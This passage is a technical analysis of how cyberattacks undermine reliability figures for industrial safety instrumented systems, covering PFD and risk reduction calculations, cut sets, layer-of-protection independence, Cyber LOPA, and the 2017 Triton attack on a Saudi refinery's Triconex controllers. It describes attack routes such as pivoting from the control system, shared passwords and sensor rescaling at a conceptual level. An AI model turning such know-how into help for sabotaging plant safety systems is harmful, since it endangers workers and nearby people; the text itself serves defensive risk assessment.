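The 2oo3 group has a PFD of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and an RRF of about 7,900. If q is 0.01, as in the example of a compromise that stays hidden for the life of the plant, the total PFD is 0.0101 and the RRF falls to about 99. The next table gives the results for other values of q, assuming the same method works equally well against one sensor or all three.

| q | RRF of one sensor | RRF of the 2oo3 group | RRF if the sensors never failed at random |
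|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 457 | 7,900 | no limit |
| 10⁻⁴ | 437 | 4,400 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 313 | 890 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻² | 82 | 99 | 100 |
| 10⁻¹ | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |

Without an attacker, three sensors give an RRF 17 times that of one sensor. With q at 0.01, they give only 1.2 times the RRF of one. A fourth sensor could raise the RRF from 99 to at most 100, because no amount of redundancy can raise it above 1/q.

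The overflow stop on the Qatar reactor needs an RRF of 113, which permits a PFD of about 0.0088. With q at 0.01, it would miss that target even if its sensor, logic solver and valve never failed at random. At the handbook's failure rates, even with a test every five months, the sensor and valve leave only about 0.001 of the permitted PFD for the logic solver and the attacker combined.

It is hard to say whether anyone can estimate q. Even without an estimate, the formula shows what a SIL claim implies about q. Anyone who claims that a stop achieves SIL 3 with attackers included is also claiming that q is below 10⁻³.

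### Attackers who create the demand

So far q has applied to ordinary demands, which arise when the BPCS fails, about once in ten years. At that rate and a PFD of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, random faults in the sensor group allow 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in about 77,000 years.

An attacker who disables the stop and then opens the inlet through the BPCS does not wait for a demand. The PFD drops out of the calculation altogether, because it measures the chance that the stop happens to be broken, and this attacker has made sure of it. What remains is the frequency with which such attacks succeed:

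accident frequency ≈ demand rate × (PFD + q) + rate of successful attacks that also create the demand

If one such attack succeeds per 1,000 years, it adds 10⁻³ accidents a year. Better hardware hardly reduces this figure, which is nearly 80 times the contribution from random faults. Ignoring q, random faults and attacks together would cause 1.22 × 10⁻³ accidents a year for a stop with one sensor and 1.01 × 10⁻³ for a stop with the 2oo3 group. The two extra sensors reduce the PFD by a factor of 17 but the accidents by only about a sixth.

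The attacker who waits for an ordinary demand, with q at 0.01 and 0.1 demands a year, also causes 10⁻³ accidents a year. The two rates match because of the numbers chosen, since a compromise that stays hidden for ten years on average will meet about one demand in that time. A more reliable BPCS would reduce only the accidents caused by the attacker who waits. If the BPCS failed once in 1,000 years, that attacker would cause only 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, but the attacker who creates the demand would still cause 10⁻³.

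The analysis so far treats the stop as the last safeguard between the rising liquid and the accident. But the Qatar reactor also has a dike, which has no program for an attacker to alter.

### Minimal cut sets

Engineers can systematically list the combinations of failures that would defeat a stop, which are called cut sets. A cut set is minimal if the stop would still work had any one of its failures not happened. Analysts find minimal cut sets with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. Nigam and colleagues give a small example in which event A alone causes the accident, as do B and C together, and E and F together. A and D together also cause it, but that cut set is not minimal because A alone is enough.

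The example is a stop with three sensors in a 2oo3 vote, a logic solver and one shutdown valve. The random probabilities below come from the previous section, except the logic solver's, which is an assumed figure for a good one.

| Minimal cut set | Probability from random faults | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The valve | 1.0 × 10⁻² | Jam it, or keep air pressure on it |
| One shared cause that disables the sensors | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Apply one method to all three |
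| The logic solver | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (assumed) | Change its program |
| Two sensors failing separately, any of three pairs | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Falsify two readings by different methods |

The probabilities of random faults add up over all the cut sets, because any of them might happen. The total here is about 1.03 × 10⁻², and the valve accounts for 98% of it. Adding a second valve reduces the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻³.

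An attacker needs only one cut set and will choose the easiest. For an attacker working over the network, that is probably the logic solver, which contributes about 1% of the total probability of random failure. One change to its program disables the stop even though the sensors and both valves still work, so the second valve does not make this attack any harder. For an employee with a spanner, the valve may be the easiest target, and then a second valve does help because both must be jammed.

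The voting logic needs particular scrutiny. Engineers add it to protect against faulty sensors, but it normally runs inside the logic solver, and Nigam and colleagues note that an attacker can tamper with a voter as with anything else. An attacker who alters it can defeat three working sensors at once.

Analysts also tend to discard large cut sets. Four independent failures with a probability of 10⁻³ each have a joint probability of 10⁻¹², too low for any plant to spend money on. An attacker with access to all four components may find it little harder to make all four fail than to make one fail. The list of cut sets is still useful, but analysts need to restore the discarded sets and rank the whole list again by how hard each set is for a specified attacker to cause. Nigam and colleagues suggest giving the list to security testers, so that they can start with single events like A instead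 of searching for them from scratch.

### Is an attack only a systematic failure?

A safety engineer might reply that IEC 61508 already covers attacks. On this view, an attack is a systematic failure because it exploits a fixed weakness in design, software or procedure and works whenever somebody repeats it. The standard deals with systematic failures through its rules on good practice, not through the PFD.

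Much of the reply is right. The classification fits, and careful specification and review remove many of the errors that an attacker could use. The analysis of consequences also carries over. Peter Bernard Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld had argued that a system's properties determine what follows from an event in the same way whether the event is accidental or deliberate. An engineer can therefore trace both through the same causal diagram. Bishop, replying to Ladkin on the mailing list, agreed with this but objected that the list of possible attacks keeps growing and that their likelihood is hard to estimate.

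The reply fails on likelihood. IEC's rules rest on experience of how often design errors cause trouble in normal service, and many errors cause none for decades because chance rarely produces the conditions that trigger them. For example, a logic solver might stop checking its inputs after it receives one particular 32-bit value. If it receives one arbitrary value every second, it will meet that value about once in 136 years, and an engineer could reasonably rank the error below a corroding valve. An attacker who has found the value by studying the software can send it on any day they choose. The error and the development practices that let it through are the same, but the failure rate is no longer negligible because the attacker controls it.

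In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson calculated how strongly this search favours the attacker. He supposed a large software product with a million bugs, each of which would turn up by chance once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in the first year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, but his figures give 1%, because 10 million hours is a hundredth of a billion. The lower figure strengthens his case.

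The calculation suits a product like Windows 2000, Anderson's example, better than it suits a logic solver. Anderson's solution is to keep the security-critical part small enough for the defenders to find its bugs. A program that compares a few readings with fixed limits comes close to that. The firmware beneath it, the network connection and the workstation on which engineers edit the program add much more code, so the calculation applies less well to a simple, hard-wired stop than to a networked controller. Defenders also have work to do besides removing bugs. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor complains that the saying "attackers need one vulnerability, defenders must be perfect" wrongly suggests that anything short of perfection is worthless.

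Some evidence also suggests that the ordinary safety process misses attacks in practice. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, studied vehicles that carry material through an underground mine, some driven by remote control from above ground. They first analysed the hazards according to IEC 62061, a machinery standard related to IEC 61508. When they then added people with malicious intent to the possible causes, they easily found hazards that the first analysis had missed, because it looks for failures and the root causes of these hazards did not count as failures. They rated the new hazards with SILs like the others, but had to take some of the countermeasures from security standards. The team was trying out its own method and gives no list of the new hazards, so the exercise cannot show how many a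 typical plant overlooks.

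## Checking whether separate protection layers still count as independent

A plant seldom relies on a stop function alone. The Qatar reactor also has a dike around the vessel, operators who can close valves by hand, and a BPCS that normally corrects a rising level before the stop is needed. Engineers call each of these a protection layer and credit it with preventing a share of the accidents. These credits determine the SIL, because the stop function has to supply only the remaining risk reduction. If one attacker can disable several layers together, the credits are too high and the SIL is too low.

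### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers often set the credits with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They list the initiating events, which are the ways the accident can start, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they multiply the frequency by the failure probability of every layer. They then add up the results and compare the total with a tolerable frequency.

The table applies this to the overflow accident, using the inputs from Tantawy and colleagues. A 1 means the layer gives no protection against that event.

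| Initiating event | Times a year | Dike fails | Safety procedure fails | Operators fail | BPCS fails | Accidents a year without the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPCS breaks down | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Other event, no procedure applies | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Other event, procedure applies | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Another such event | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
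| Attack on the BPCS | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | | | | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ |

The target is 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, so the stop function needs a risk reduction factor of 113. Breakdowns of the basic process control system account for 88% of the total, because that system cannot protect the reactor against its own failure.

### Why the layers must be independent

Two events are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other. An engineer can only multiply their probabilities to get the chance that both happen when the events are independent.

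Every row of the table includes a BPCS failure, either as the initiating event or as a layer that failed. The calculation should therefore use the probability that the stop fails when the BPCS has already failed. LOPA instead uses the stop's ordinary PFD, which equals that probability only if the two systems are independent.

An RRF of 113 allows the stop to fail in about 0.885% of BPCS failures. Suppose that one BPCS failure in 200 (0.5%) also disables the stop, for example because the two share a power supply. The stop's own hardware may then fail on only about 0.385% of demands, which raises its required RRF from 113 to about 260. If one BPCS failure in 113 also disabled the stop, the target could be met only if the stop's own hardware never failed.

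One in 200 is 0.5%, the lowest β that the IEC 61508 checklist allows between redundant channels of a logic solver. LOPA in effect assumes a β of zero between the BPCS and the SIS. The comparison is a little unfair because redundant channels are usually identical, while the BPCS and the SIS are meant to be separate, though someone still has to check that they are.

*ICT Security and Independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2021), a SINTEF report for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, says that teams often don't check whether protection layers are independent. They normally take failure probabilities from standard tables and multiply them. How carefully they look for dependencies depends on their competence and time, and nobody verifies that β between the layers is zero. The report adds that the original developers of LOPA have made similar observations.

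### The data link between the two systems

The usual justification for multiplying the failure probabilities of the BPCS and the SIS is that the two systems are physically separate. Tantawy and colleagues accept this for hardware faults but argue that the data link between the systems breaks the independence assumption for attacks.

An intruder can reach the SIS in two ways. A direct attack exploits a weakness in the SIS itself, either from a machine on the control network or by intercepting traffic on the link between the BPCS and the SIS. In a pivot attack, the intruder takes over the BPCS and then uses the link to get into the SIS. A pivot can be the easier route because the SIS trusts the BPCS. An intruder who starts in the SIS may also be able to use the link to get into the BPCS.

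Process Engineering's *Open to cyber attack* quotes a requirement from the standards that a failure of the communication interface of a safety instrumented system (SIS) must not stop the SIS from bringing the process to a safe state. This covers a broken cable or a crashed interface card, but not an intruder who attacks through a working link.

A firewall on the link may not help either. Many transmitters report a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. Onshus and colleagues give the example of an SIS that receives 16 milliamperes instead of the 8 that would have triggered the stop. Both values are within the valid range, so a firewall that checks only the range will let the false one through.

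### The joint probability of compromise

Cyber LOPA, the method that Tantawy and colleagues propose, replaces the assumption of independence with four probabilities. These are the values in their reactor case:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A direct attack compromises the BPCS | 0.033 |
| A direct attack compromises the SIS | 0.003 |
| An intruder in the BPCS gets into the SIS | 0.0426 |
| An intruder in the SIS gets into the BPCS | 0.2813 |

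An attacker can end up with both systems in three ways, and their probabilities add up:

- Direct attacks succeed against both: 0.033 × 0.003 = 0.0001.
- A direct attack succeeds only against the BPCS, and the intruder crosses to the SIS: 0.033 × 0.997 × 0.0426 = 0.0014.
- A direct attack succeeds only against the SIS, and the intruder crosses to the BPCS: 0.003 × 0.967 × 0.2813 = 0.0008.

The total probability that both the SIS and the BPCS are compromised is 0.0023. Counting both routes, the SIS is compromised with probability 0.0044 and the BPCS with probability 0.034. Multiplying these as if the two events were independent gives 0.00015, about one-fifteenth of the correct figure.

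### The required reliability of the SIS

The SIS and the BPCS can also fail through ordinary hardware faults. Cyber LOPA therefore adds up four combinations in which both systems are out of action: both have hardware faults, both are compromised, or either one has a fault while the other is compromised. It puts the sum into the LOPA calculation and solves for the highest PFD the SIS hardware may have.

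Let s be the probability of a successful direct attack on the SIS, and p the probability that an intruder in the BPCS gets into the SIS. With the reactor's values for everything else, the constraint is

PFD ≤ [1 − 148.7·s − 7.6·p·(1 − s)] / [(116.9 − 7.6·p)·(1 − s)]

The 1 in the numerator is the target of one accident per million years. The next two terms subtract the accidents per million years caused by direct attacks on the SIS and by attacks through the BPCS. The remainder is the accident rate allowed for hardware faults. The denominator, about 117, is the number of accidents per million years that would happen if the SIS hardware were out of order.

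With s at 0.003 and p at 0.0426, direct attacks on the SIS account for 0.45 of the permitted accident, and attacks on it through the BPCS account for 0.32. Together they take up 77% of the target, leaving 23% for hardware faults. Dividing 116.2 by 0.232 gives an RRF of about 500.

The next table gives the RRF for other values of s, with and without the route from the BPCS to the SIS.

| Probability of a successful direct attack on the SIS | RRF if the BPCS gives no way into the SIS | RRF if an intruder crosses with probability 0.0426 |
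|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 172 |
| 0.001 | 137 | 220 |
| 0.002 | 166 | 306 |
| 0.003 | 210 | 500 |
| 0.004 | 287 | 1,400 |
| 0.005 | 453 | impossible |
| 0.006 | 1,080 | impossible |
| 0.007 | impossible | impossible |

In the first row, even a perfectly secured SIS needs an RRF of 117, not 113, because attackers can still disable the BPCS. This raises the BPCS's probability of failing as a protection layer from 0.1 to about 0.13, so the SIS has to provide more risk reduction.

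"Impossible" means that attacks alone exceed the target, so an SIS whose hardware never failed would still be inadequate. If attackers cannot get in through the BPCS, this happens once s exceeds 0.0067 (1/148.7). If the SIS resists every direct attack, it happens once p exceeds 0.132.

Removing the data link in both directions would reduce the required RRF from 500 to about 180 if s stays at 0.003. In this example, that does more than most hardware improvements could. The real benefit might be larger, because some direct attacks also use the link.

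### Errors in the published figures

The paper's main results can be reproduced from its inputs, but three of its numbers are wrong. One is the difference between the classical and the new RRF, which the paper gives as 378. The correct value is 500 − 113 = 387, so the digits were probably swapped.

The second error is in the paper's example of the design process, in which engineers choose target values, design an SIS, estimate its reliability and resistance to attack, and check whether it satisfies the constraint. The first design has an RRF of 600, with s at 0.004 and p at 0.03. The paper says these attack probabilities require an RRF of 643, but the constraint gives about 650. The design fails either way. The paper accepts a revised design with an RRF of exactly 650, which has no margin by the corrected figure.

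The third error is in the probability of 0.2813 that an intruder in the SIS gets into the BPCS. The intruder must intercept the traffic (0.5), know the Modbus protocol (0.5), and succeed with at least one of three techniques, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.5. The published figure comes from adding these last three probabilities, but their sum is 1.125, and a probability cannot exceed 1. If the techniques succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.78, and the probability of getting into the BPCS is 0.195. The required RRF then falls from 500 to about 450, so this error makes the result slightly too cautious.

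### How much the reactor case can support

Tantawy and colleagues based their attack probabilities on their experience of attacking their own test installation and on a US government database of known vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that no agreed data exist. They had even less basis for the probabilities of attack on the SIS, because the paper does not carry out its detailed design. They chose 0.003 as a reasonable value and read 0.0426 off the curve for an RRF of 500. The example therefore shows how the method works but does not show that reactors of this kind need an RRF of 500. People also disagree more widely about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities.

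The result is also very sensitive to s. When the attack probabilities are small, a change of 0.001 in s changes the RRF by about 15%, and near the boundary by about 80% or more. In the right-hand column of the table, going from 0.003 to 0.004 nearly triples the RRF. The paper recommends designing as far from the boundary as possible and says the probabilities must be accurate to about 0.001. Estimates of an attacker's success based on judgement are unlikely to be that accurate.

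The method also needs an attack frequency, which the example sets at one attack per 100 years. The authors suggest estimating the frequency of insider attacks from the number of employees with access to each network and their working hours. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack, and that the rate changes over time.

The attack row has a further problem, which the paper does not discuss. The formula treats an attack on the BPCS like any other initiating event and still gives the BPCS credit as a protection layer, but the paper's LOPA sheet has a 1 in that cell, meaning no credit. The right choice depends on what the attack frequency counts. In one place, the paper describes it as the frequency of attackers getting into the control network, who may or may not then take over the BPCS. In another, it is the rate of BPCS security failures, in which case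 the BPCS has already been lost and should get no credit.

On the second reading, the dike and the operators leave 10⁻⁵ accidents a year for the SIS to prevent. An intruder in the BPCS has a probability of about 0.045 of compromising the SIS, through the link or directly, and this adds 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ accidents a year. The formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the same row. With the higher figure, the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ even with perfect SIS hardware, so no design with these attack probabilities would meet the target, including the one with an RRF of 500.

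The basic argument that a link makes the two systems dependent still holds, but plant operators should not take an RRF from these curves and order equipment to match.

### What else the layers share

Cyber LOPA models one connection, the data link, but real plants have many more. Onshus and colleagues describe Norwegian offshore installations that have a control system and three safety systems for process shutdown, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas detection. These systems may share equipment such as operator stations, firewalls, configuration tools, clocks, and login servers. Some installations put the safety systems on their own network, but so many messages have to pass between the networks that the separation may do little more than reduce traffic.

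The report found no systematic analysis of dependencies between the systems. Neither suppliers nor operators had documents showing that the systems were independent, so the report concludes that the requirement may have been met but nobody can demonstrate it. The evidence comes from interviews and a literature review, not from tests of installations, so it doesn't show how often independence fails.

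Consultants describe similar patterns. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack*, from the functional-safety firm exida, lists three ways one intrusion can defeat several layers: bypassing safety functions from an operator's workstation, using one engineering workstation or laptop to configure both control and safety devices, and sharing passwords. Chemical Processing's *When the Process Hazard Is the Network*, by Denrich Sananda of Arista Cyber, adds poor separation between control and safety networks and always-on remote access. Sananda writes that these weaknesses build up over years as a plant adds connections, and that ordinary safety reviews do not check for them. Both firms sell help with such problems, but their lists overlap with SINTEF's.

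Shared passwords would make an attacker more likely to compromise both the reactor's BPCS and its SIS. Cyber LOPA assumes that direct attacks on the two systems succeed independently, so the probability that both succeed is only 0.0001. If any password that opened the SIS also opened the BPCS, every successful direct attack on the SIS would compromise both systems, and that probability would rise to 0.003. When attacks that reach the SIS from the BPCS over the data link are included, shared passwords would raise the probability of losing both systems from 0.0023 to 0.0043.

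*Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) describes laboratory tests of one kind of shared station, the computer that technicians use to configure sensors and valves remotely. The research institute SRI International did the work for a group of oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security. Many of these sensors and valves carry digital messages on the same wires as the analogue signal, using a protocol called HART that has no built-in security. In four assessments with different vendors' products, testers acting as an attacker who had taken over the computer could change the settings of safety instruments without detection. Some changes could have made a plant unsafe. The testers had only a few weeks of hands-on time for each assessment.

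If one such computer managed both level sensors on the Qatar reactor, LT-01 and LT-02, an intruder could rescale them so that both read low. The BPCS would then keep filling the vessel, and the SIS would leave the shutdown valve open. The intruder would not need to compromise either controller or use the link between them.

### Products that combine control and safety

Some vendors sell control and safety functions in one product, with shared parts. IEC 61511 does not rule this out. Onshus and colleagues report that if a basic process control system does not itself meet the standard, it must be separate enough from the safety instrumented system that the safety integrity of the latter is not compromised. A note allows shared equipment if a fault in it cannot disable the safety functions.

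Cost is the most obvious reason to integrate. In *CYBER and IEC61511*, de Salis (2021) writes that a manufacturer can make one controller for both purposes more cheaply, and that a plant can keep one set of spare parts. Oil companies also want data from every system sent ashore, partly so that fewer people have to work offshore. Onshus and colleagues think the industry's survival may depend on this. Having fewer people offshore also exposes fewer people to the hazard, a safety benefit that LOPA for a single accident does not count.

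Integration can also improve security. Tinnel and Lindqvist compared connecting the configuration computer to safety instruments through the SIS with connecting it through a multiplexer, a device that simply forwards commands. The route through the SIS carried less risk of unauthorised changes when the SIS's protective features were switched on. Otherwise the risk was the same. A separate system with an unchecked route to its instruments can therefore be less secure than an integrated one that checks the commands passing through it.

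Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, argue that an SIS should be strictly separate from the control system, with at least its own power supply, cabling, sensors and final elements, logic solver and memory. If control software shares a processor with safety software, it can lock up the computer or overwrite memory that the safety functions need. Vendors use partitions and firewalls to prevent this, but these are imperfect, and vendors can be reluctant to share their test reports. Much of the paper's case rests on general reasoning and historical analogies, including the vulnerability of Roman aqueducts.

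de Salis makes a point that applies even to two separate boxes. If the BPCS and the SIS use the same kind of controller, the technique that defeats one will probably defeat the other. Buying both from one product family therefore saves money on spares but gives the attacker only one system to learn.

The disagreement depends on how well the partition inside a combined product resists an attacker who has already taken over the control side. For the reactor, the Cyber LOPA formula allows a probability of at most 0.13 that the attacker crosses the partition, even assuming perfect hardware and no direct attacks. If the attack frequency counts takeovers of the BPCS, the limit is about 0.06. A certificate based on random faults and good design practice does not state how likely an attacker is to cross the partition. A plant with two separate systems can at least cut the link between them, which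 is impossible when control and safety share a processor.

### Going through the layers one at a time

de Salis recommends listing the safeguards against each major accident and asking which of them an attacker could reach over a network. A pressure relief valve is out of reach, but an automated alarm is not. He regards this as a qualitative exercise because there are too few data for anything more precise.

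For the overflow accident, the list can start from an intruder who has taken over the BPCS:

| Layer | Probability of failure in the LOPA | What it shares with the BPCS | Probability of failure against this intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dike | 0.01 | Nothing | 0.01 |
| Operators closing valves | 0.1 | Level display and alarms | Up to 1 |
| BPCS | 0.1 | It is the system under attack | 1 |
| Stop function with an RRF of 500 | 0.002 | Data link, possibly workstations and passwords | About 0.047 |

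It is easy to overlook that the credit for operator intervention can depend on the BPCS. Operators who get the level from the BPCS will have no reason to close a valve if the screen shows a normal reading. Tantawy and colleagues nevertheless assume that every layer other than the BPCS and the SIS is independent of both. A gauge on the vessel whose reading does not pass through the control system would restore some of the credit, if someone looks at it in time. Some LOPA teams give no credit for human intervention at all, which is right for this row of the calculation.

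If one such intrusion happens every 100 years and operators see a false reading, the accident frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.047, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year. That is nearly five times the target, from a row that contributed less than 1% of the original LOPA total. This row alone would stay within the target only if an intruder in the BPCS had less than a one-in-100 chance of finding the stop function out of order or disabling it.

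## The 2017 attack on a Triconex safety controller

In 2017, intruders loaded malware onto the safety controllers of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. It was the first reported cyberattack on a safety instrumented system, so it provides a real case for checking the PFD's assumptions. Security firms called the malware Triton or Trisis, and the US government called it HatMan.

### The refinery and its controllers

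According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a reconstruction from published accounts, the refinery belonged to the Rabigh Refining & Petrochemical Company. US prosecutors have never named the refinery in their announcements. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast.

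The refinery's SIS used Tricon controllers from the Triconex range made by the French company Schneider Electric. They protected equipment including the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, which handles hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous and flammable gas. A failure to stop either one in an emergency could have caused an explosion or a toxic release.

A Tricon has three main processors that run the same program and check one another. If one fails, the other two can keep running. Schneider Electric sells the Tricon for stop functions up to SIL 3.

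### Two shutdowns

By May 2017, the intruders had got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. Around the end of that month, they used stolen administrator passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers.

On 2 June, one controller shut down and production stopped. Schneider Electric's engineers examined the controller, found nothing wrong and blamed a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after a week. The engineers had mistaken a shutdown caused by the attack for a spurious trip, which was understandable because faults cause nearly all unneeded trips and nobody had reported an attack on such a controller before.

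At 7:43 pm on Friday 4 August, six controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems far too low for the whole site. Rhysider, who presents the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, says the refinery produces 140 million barrels of products a year, or 3.8 million in ten days. The loss would then be about 25 cents a barrel.

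Rhysider interviewed two of the investigators, Julian Gutmanis and Naser Aldossary. Gutmanis recalls that the plant first asked him to join a phone call about mechanical problems and mentioned only the August shutdown. He became alarmed when he heard that the emergency shutdown system had tripped on a Friday night and that staff had seen odd logins. Even then, he first suspected an employee or a contractor rather than a remote attacker.

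His team compared the program running in the controllers with the copy on the engineering workstation and found differences in the inputs and outputs that would shut down the plant. They also found the attackers' software on the workstation, and firewall records showed that somebody had logged in from outside the company.

Each controller accepts a new program only if someone has turned its physical key to the program position. Staff had left the key in that position on all six controllers. An alarm reported this every day, and operators cleared it each time.

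Gutmanis arrived about two weeks after the August shutdown. Management had already decided to restart the refinery because leaving it idle was expensive. The intruders were still active, and someone deleted their software from the workstation during the investigation.

### Sanctions and an indictment

On 23 October 2020, the U.S. Treasury Department (2020) sanctioned a Russian state institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), under a law against undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reports that the Treasury described the institute as connected to Triton.

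A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists the charges as conspiracy to damage an energy facility, an attempt to do so, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the third up to five.

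The Treasury and the FBI both blame the institute, which has publicly described its work on such threats as defensive. The Department of Justice notes that the charges against Gladkikh are allegations. Its announcement describes what prosecutors believe he did but not the evidence they would use to prove it.

### Why the controllers tripped

The usual explanation for the shutdown is that the attackers made a mistake. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware and put the plant into a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the application code in the redundant processors failed a validation check. StJohn-Green, a British security engineer, also concludes in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* that an error by the attackers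 set off the check between the three processors.

The accounts differ on details. Rhysider describes controllers that could not handle the change and rebooted, while Idaho National Laboratory traces the August shutdown to a redundancy alarm in the burner controller. The FBI does not explain what the bugs were. The shutdowns were probably accidental, because anyone who only wanted to stop production could have done it through the ordinary control system, and the August trip exposed an operation that the attackers had spent months preparing. They later broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded, so they might have tripped it on purpose to watch, but the trip also gave investigators the attackers' software.

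The refinery stopped because a check treated a mismatch between processors as a fault, and the controller's fail-safe design responds to such a fault by shutting down. Triple redundancy contributed to the safe outcome by providing copies to compare, but voting alone does not explain it, since a two-out-of-three vote is meant to overrule one odd processor and keep the plant running. If the malware simply crashed a processor, as Rhysider's version suggests, a fail-safe controller with one processor might have tripped too.

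This kind of comparison detects only disagreement among the three processors, so an attacker who made the same working change to each copy of the program would probably pass it. MITRE's *Implement Redundant Processing and Memory*, guidance for device makers, recommends redundant processors as a defense against attacks that cannot affect each of them identically, but warns that a motivated adversary may coordinate attacks on several at once.

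Counting only the known attempts will make the check look like a more reliable defence than it is. Investigators know about these two because the controllers tripped. An attempt that passed the check would have caused no shutdown, and perhaps no investigation.

The attackers also improved their software between attempts. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises the indictment's account of the two attempts. The first version of the software caused a shutdown within minutes. The second, which the attackers had adapted to this model of controller, spread to other controllers over a period of hours before causing a shutdown, and a third version might not have caused one.

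### How the assumptions fared

Of the random-fault assumptions, the one that channels fail independently fit the attack worst. If each controller tripped unnecessarily once in ten years, which is a pessimistic rate, the chance of a given controller tripping in a given hour would be about one in 88,000. The chance of six controllers independently tripping in the same hour would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. But the same workstation could reach all six, and staff had left the key in the same position on each. The beta factors that engineers assign to logic solvers, at most 5% in the IEC 61508 checklist, do not describe a situation like this.

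Redundancy inside each controller did not help either. The controller's three processors are supposed to run the same program, so they protect against one processor breaking but not against someone loading a new program, which changes what all three are meant to do.

The assumption that tests reveal failures and that repairs restore the channel held only in part. The controllers' diagnostics revealed a problem in June, in time to prevent harm. But the engineers were looking for a broken part, and when they returned the controller to service, the intruders still had access to it and kept that access for another nine weeks. The PFD calculation also assumes that somebody repairs detected faults within days, but nobody acted on the alarm about the key.

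The intrusion also left signs outside the SIS. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that acting on these could have cut the time needed to recognise the attack to less than ten days. This is probably optimistic, because the laboratory compiled the list afterwards, knowing what had happened. Staff in a busy control room would have had to distinguish the same signs from everything else that looked slightly odd that summer.

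Published accounts give no indication that the process was in danger at either shutdown, so the attack did not test the assumption that demands come at times unrelated to failures. That assumption would not have been safe to rely on, because the attackers had access to the distributed control system, the refinery's BPCS, and might have been able to use it to create a demand when they chose.

The two remaining assumptions are that failures arrive at a constant rate and that past data predict future failures. In a promotional film that Rhysider plays in his podcast, Schneider Electric claims that Triconex systems have run for more than 600 million hours without a failure on demand. If true, this is good evidence about ordinary faults. If each system faced one demand every ten years, 600 million hours would include about 6,850 demands. No failures among them would give 95% confidence that the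 PFD is below 3/6,850, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the SIL 3 band.

That record did not reveal the weaknesses that the malware targeted in 2017. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, Schneider Electric and government analysts found two flaws in the controller's firmware while investigating the malware. Both involved memory that a program should not have been able to manipulate. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the security firm's first analysis, had wrongly concluded that the attack used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products.

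Security Affairs reports that Schneider Electric nevertheless said the root cause was the customer's failure to follow security procedures. That explanation was partly justified, since the malware could install itself only with the key in the program position. But the malware also targeted the two flaws, which the customer could not have known about.

The incident would hardly show up in the reliability data. A maintenance clerk would have recorded the June shutdown as an unneeded trip with a mechanical cause. That counts as a safe failure, the way the controller was designed to fail, so it adds nothing to λDU.

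Both shutdowns were consistent with a SIL 3 rating, because in each case the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. But the rating provides little evidence of safety against someone who could rewrite the controllers' memory.

### If the check had not caught it

Without the trips, the refinery would probably have kept running normally for a while. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), the government's first report on the malware, points out that safety systems do not control the process, so degrading one does not by itself disrupt the process. The danger comes when the process is also disturbed.

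How likely that was depends mainly on what the attackers would have done next. If they had silently disabled one stop function on 2 June and then waited, and demands on it arose once in ten years on average, the chance of an ordinary demand in the 63 days to 4 August would be 0.1 × 63/365, or about 1.7%. If they had disabled ten such functions, the chance of at least one demand would be about 16%. These chances are not small for an accident that could kill people, but most likely nothing would have happened in those nine weeks, and nobody would have known that the protection was gone. An attacker who also disturbed the process could have caused a demand instead of waiting for one.

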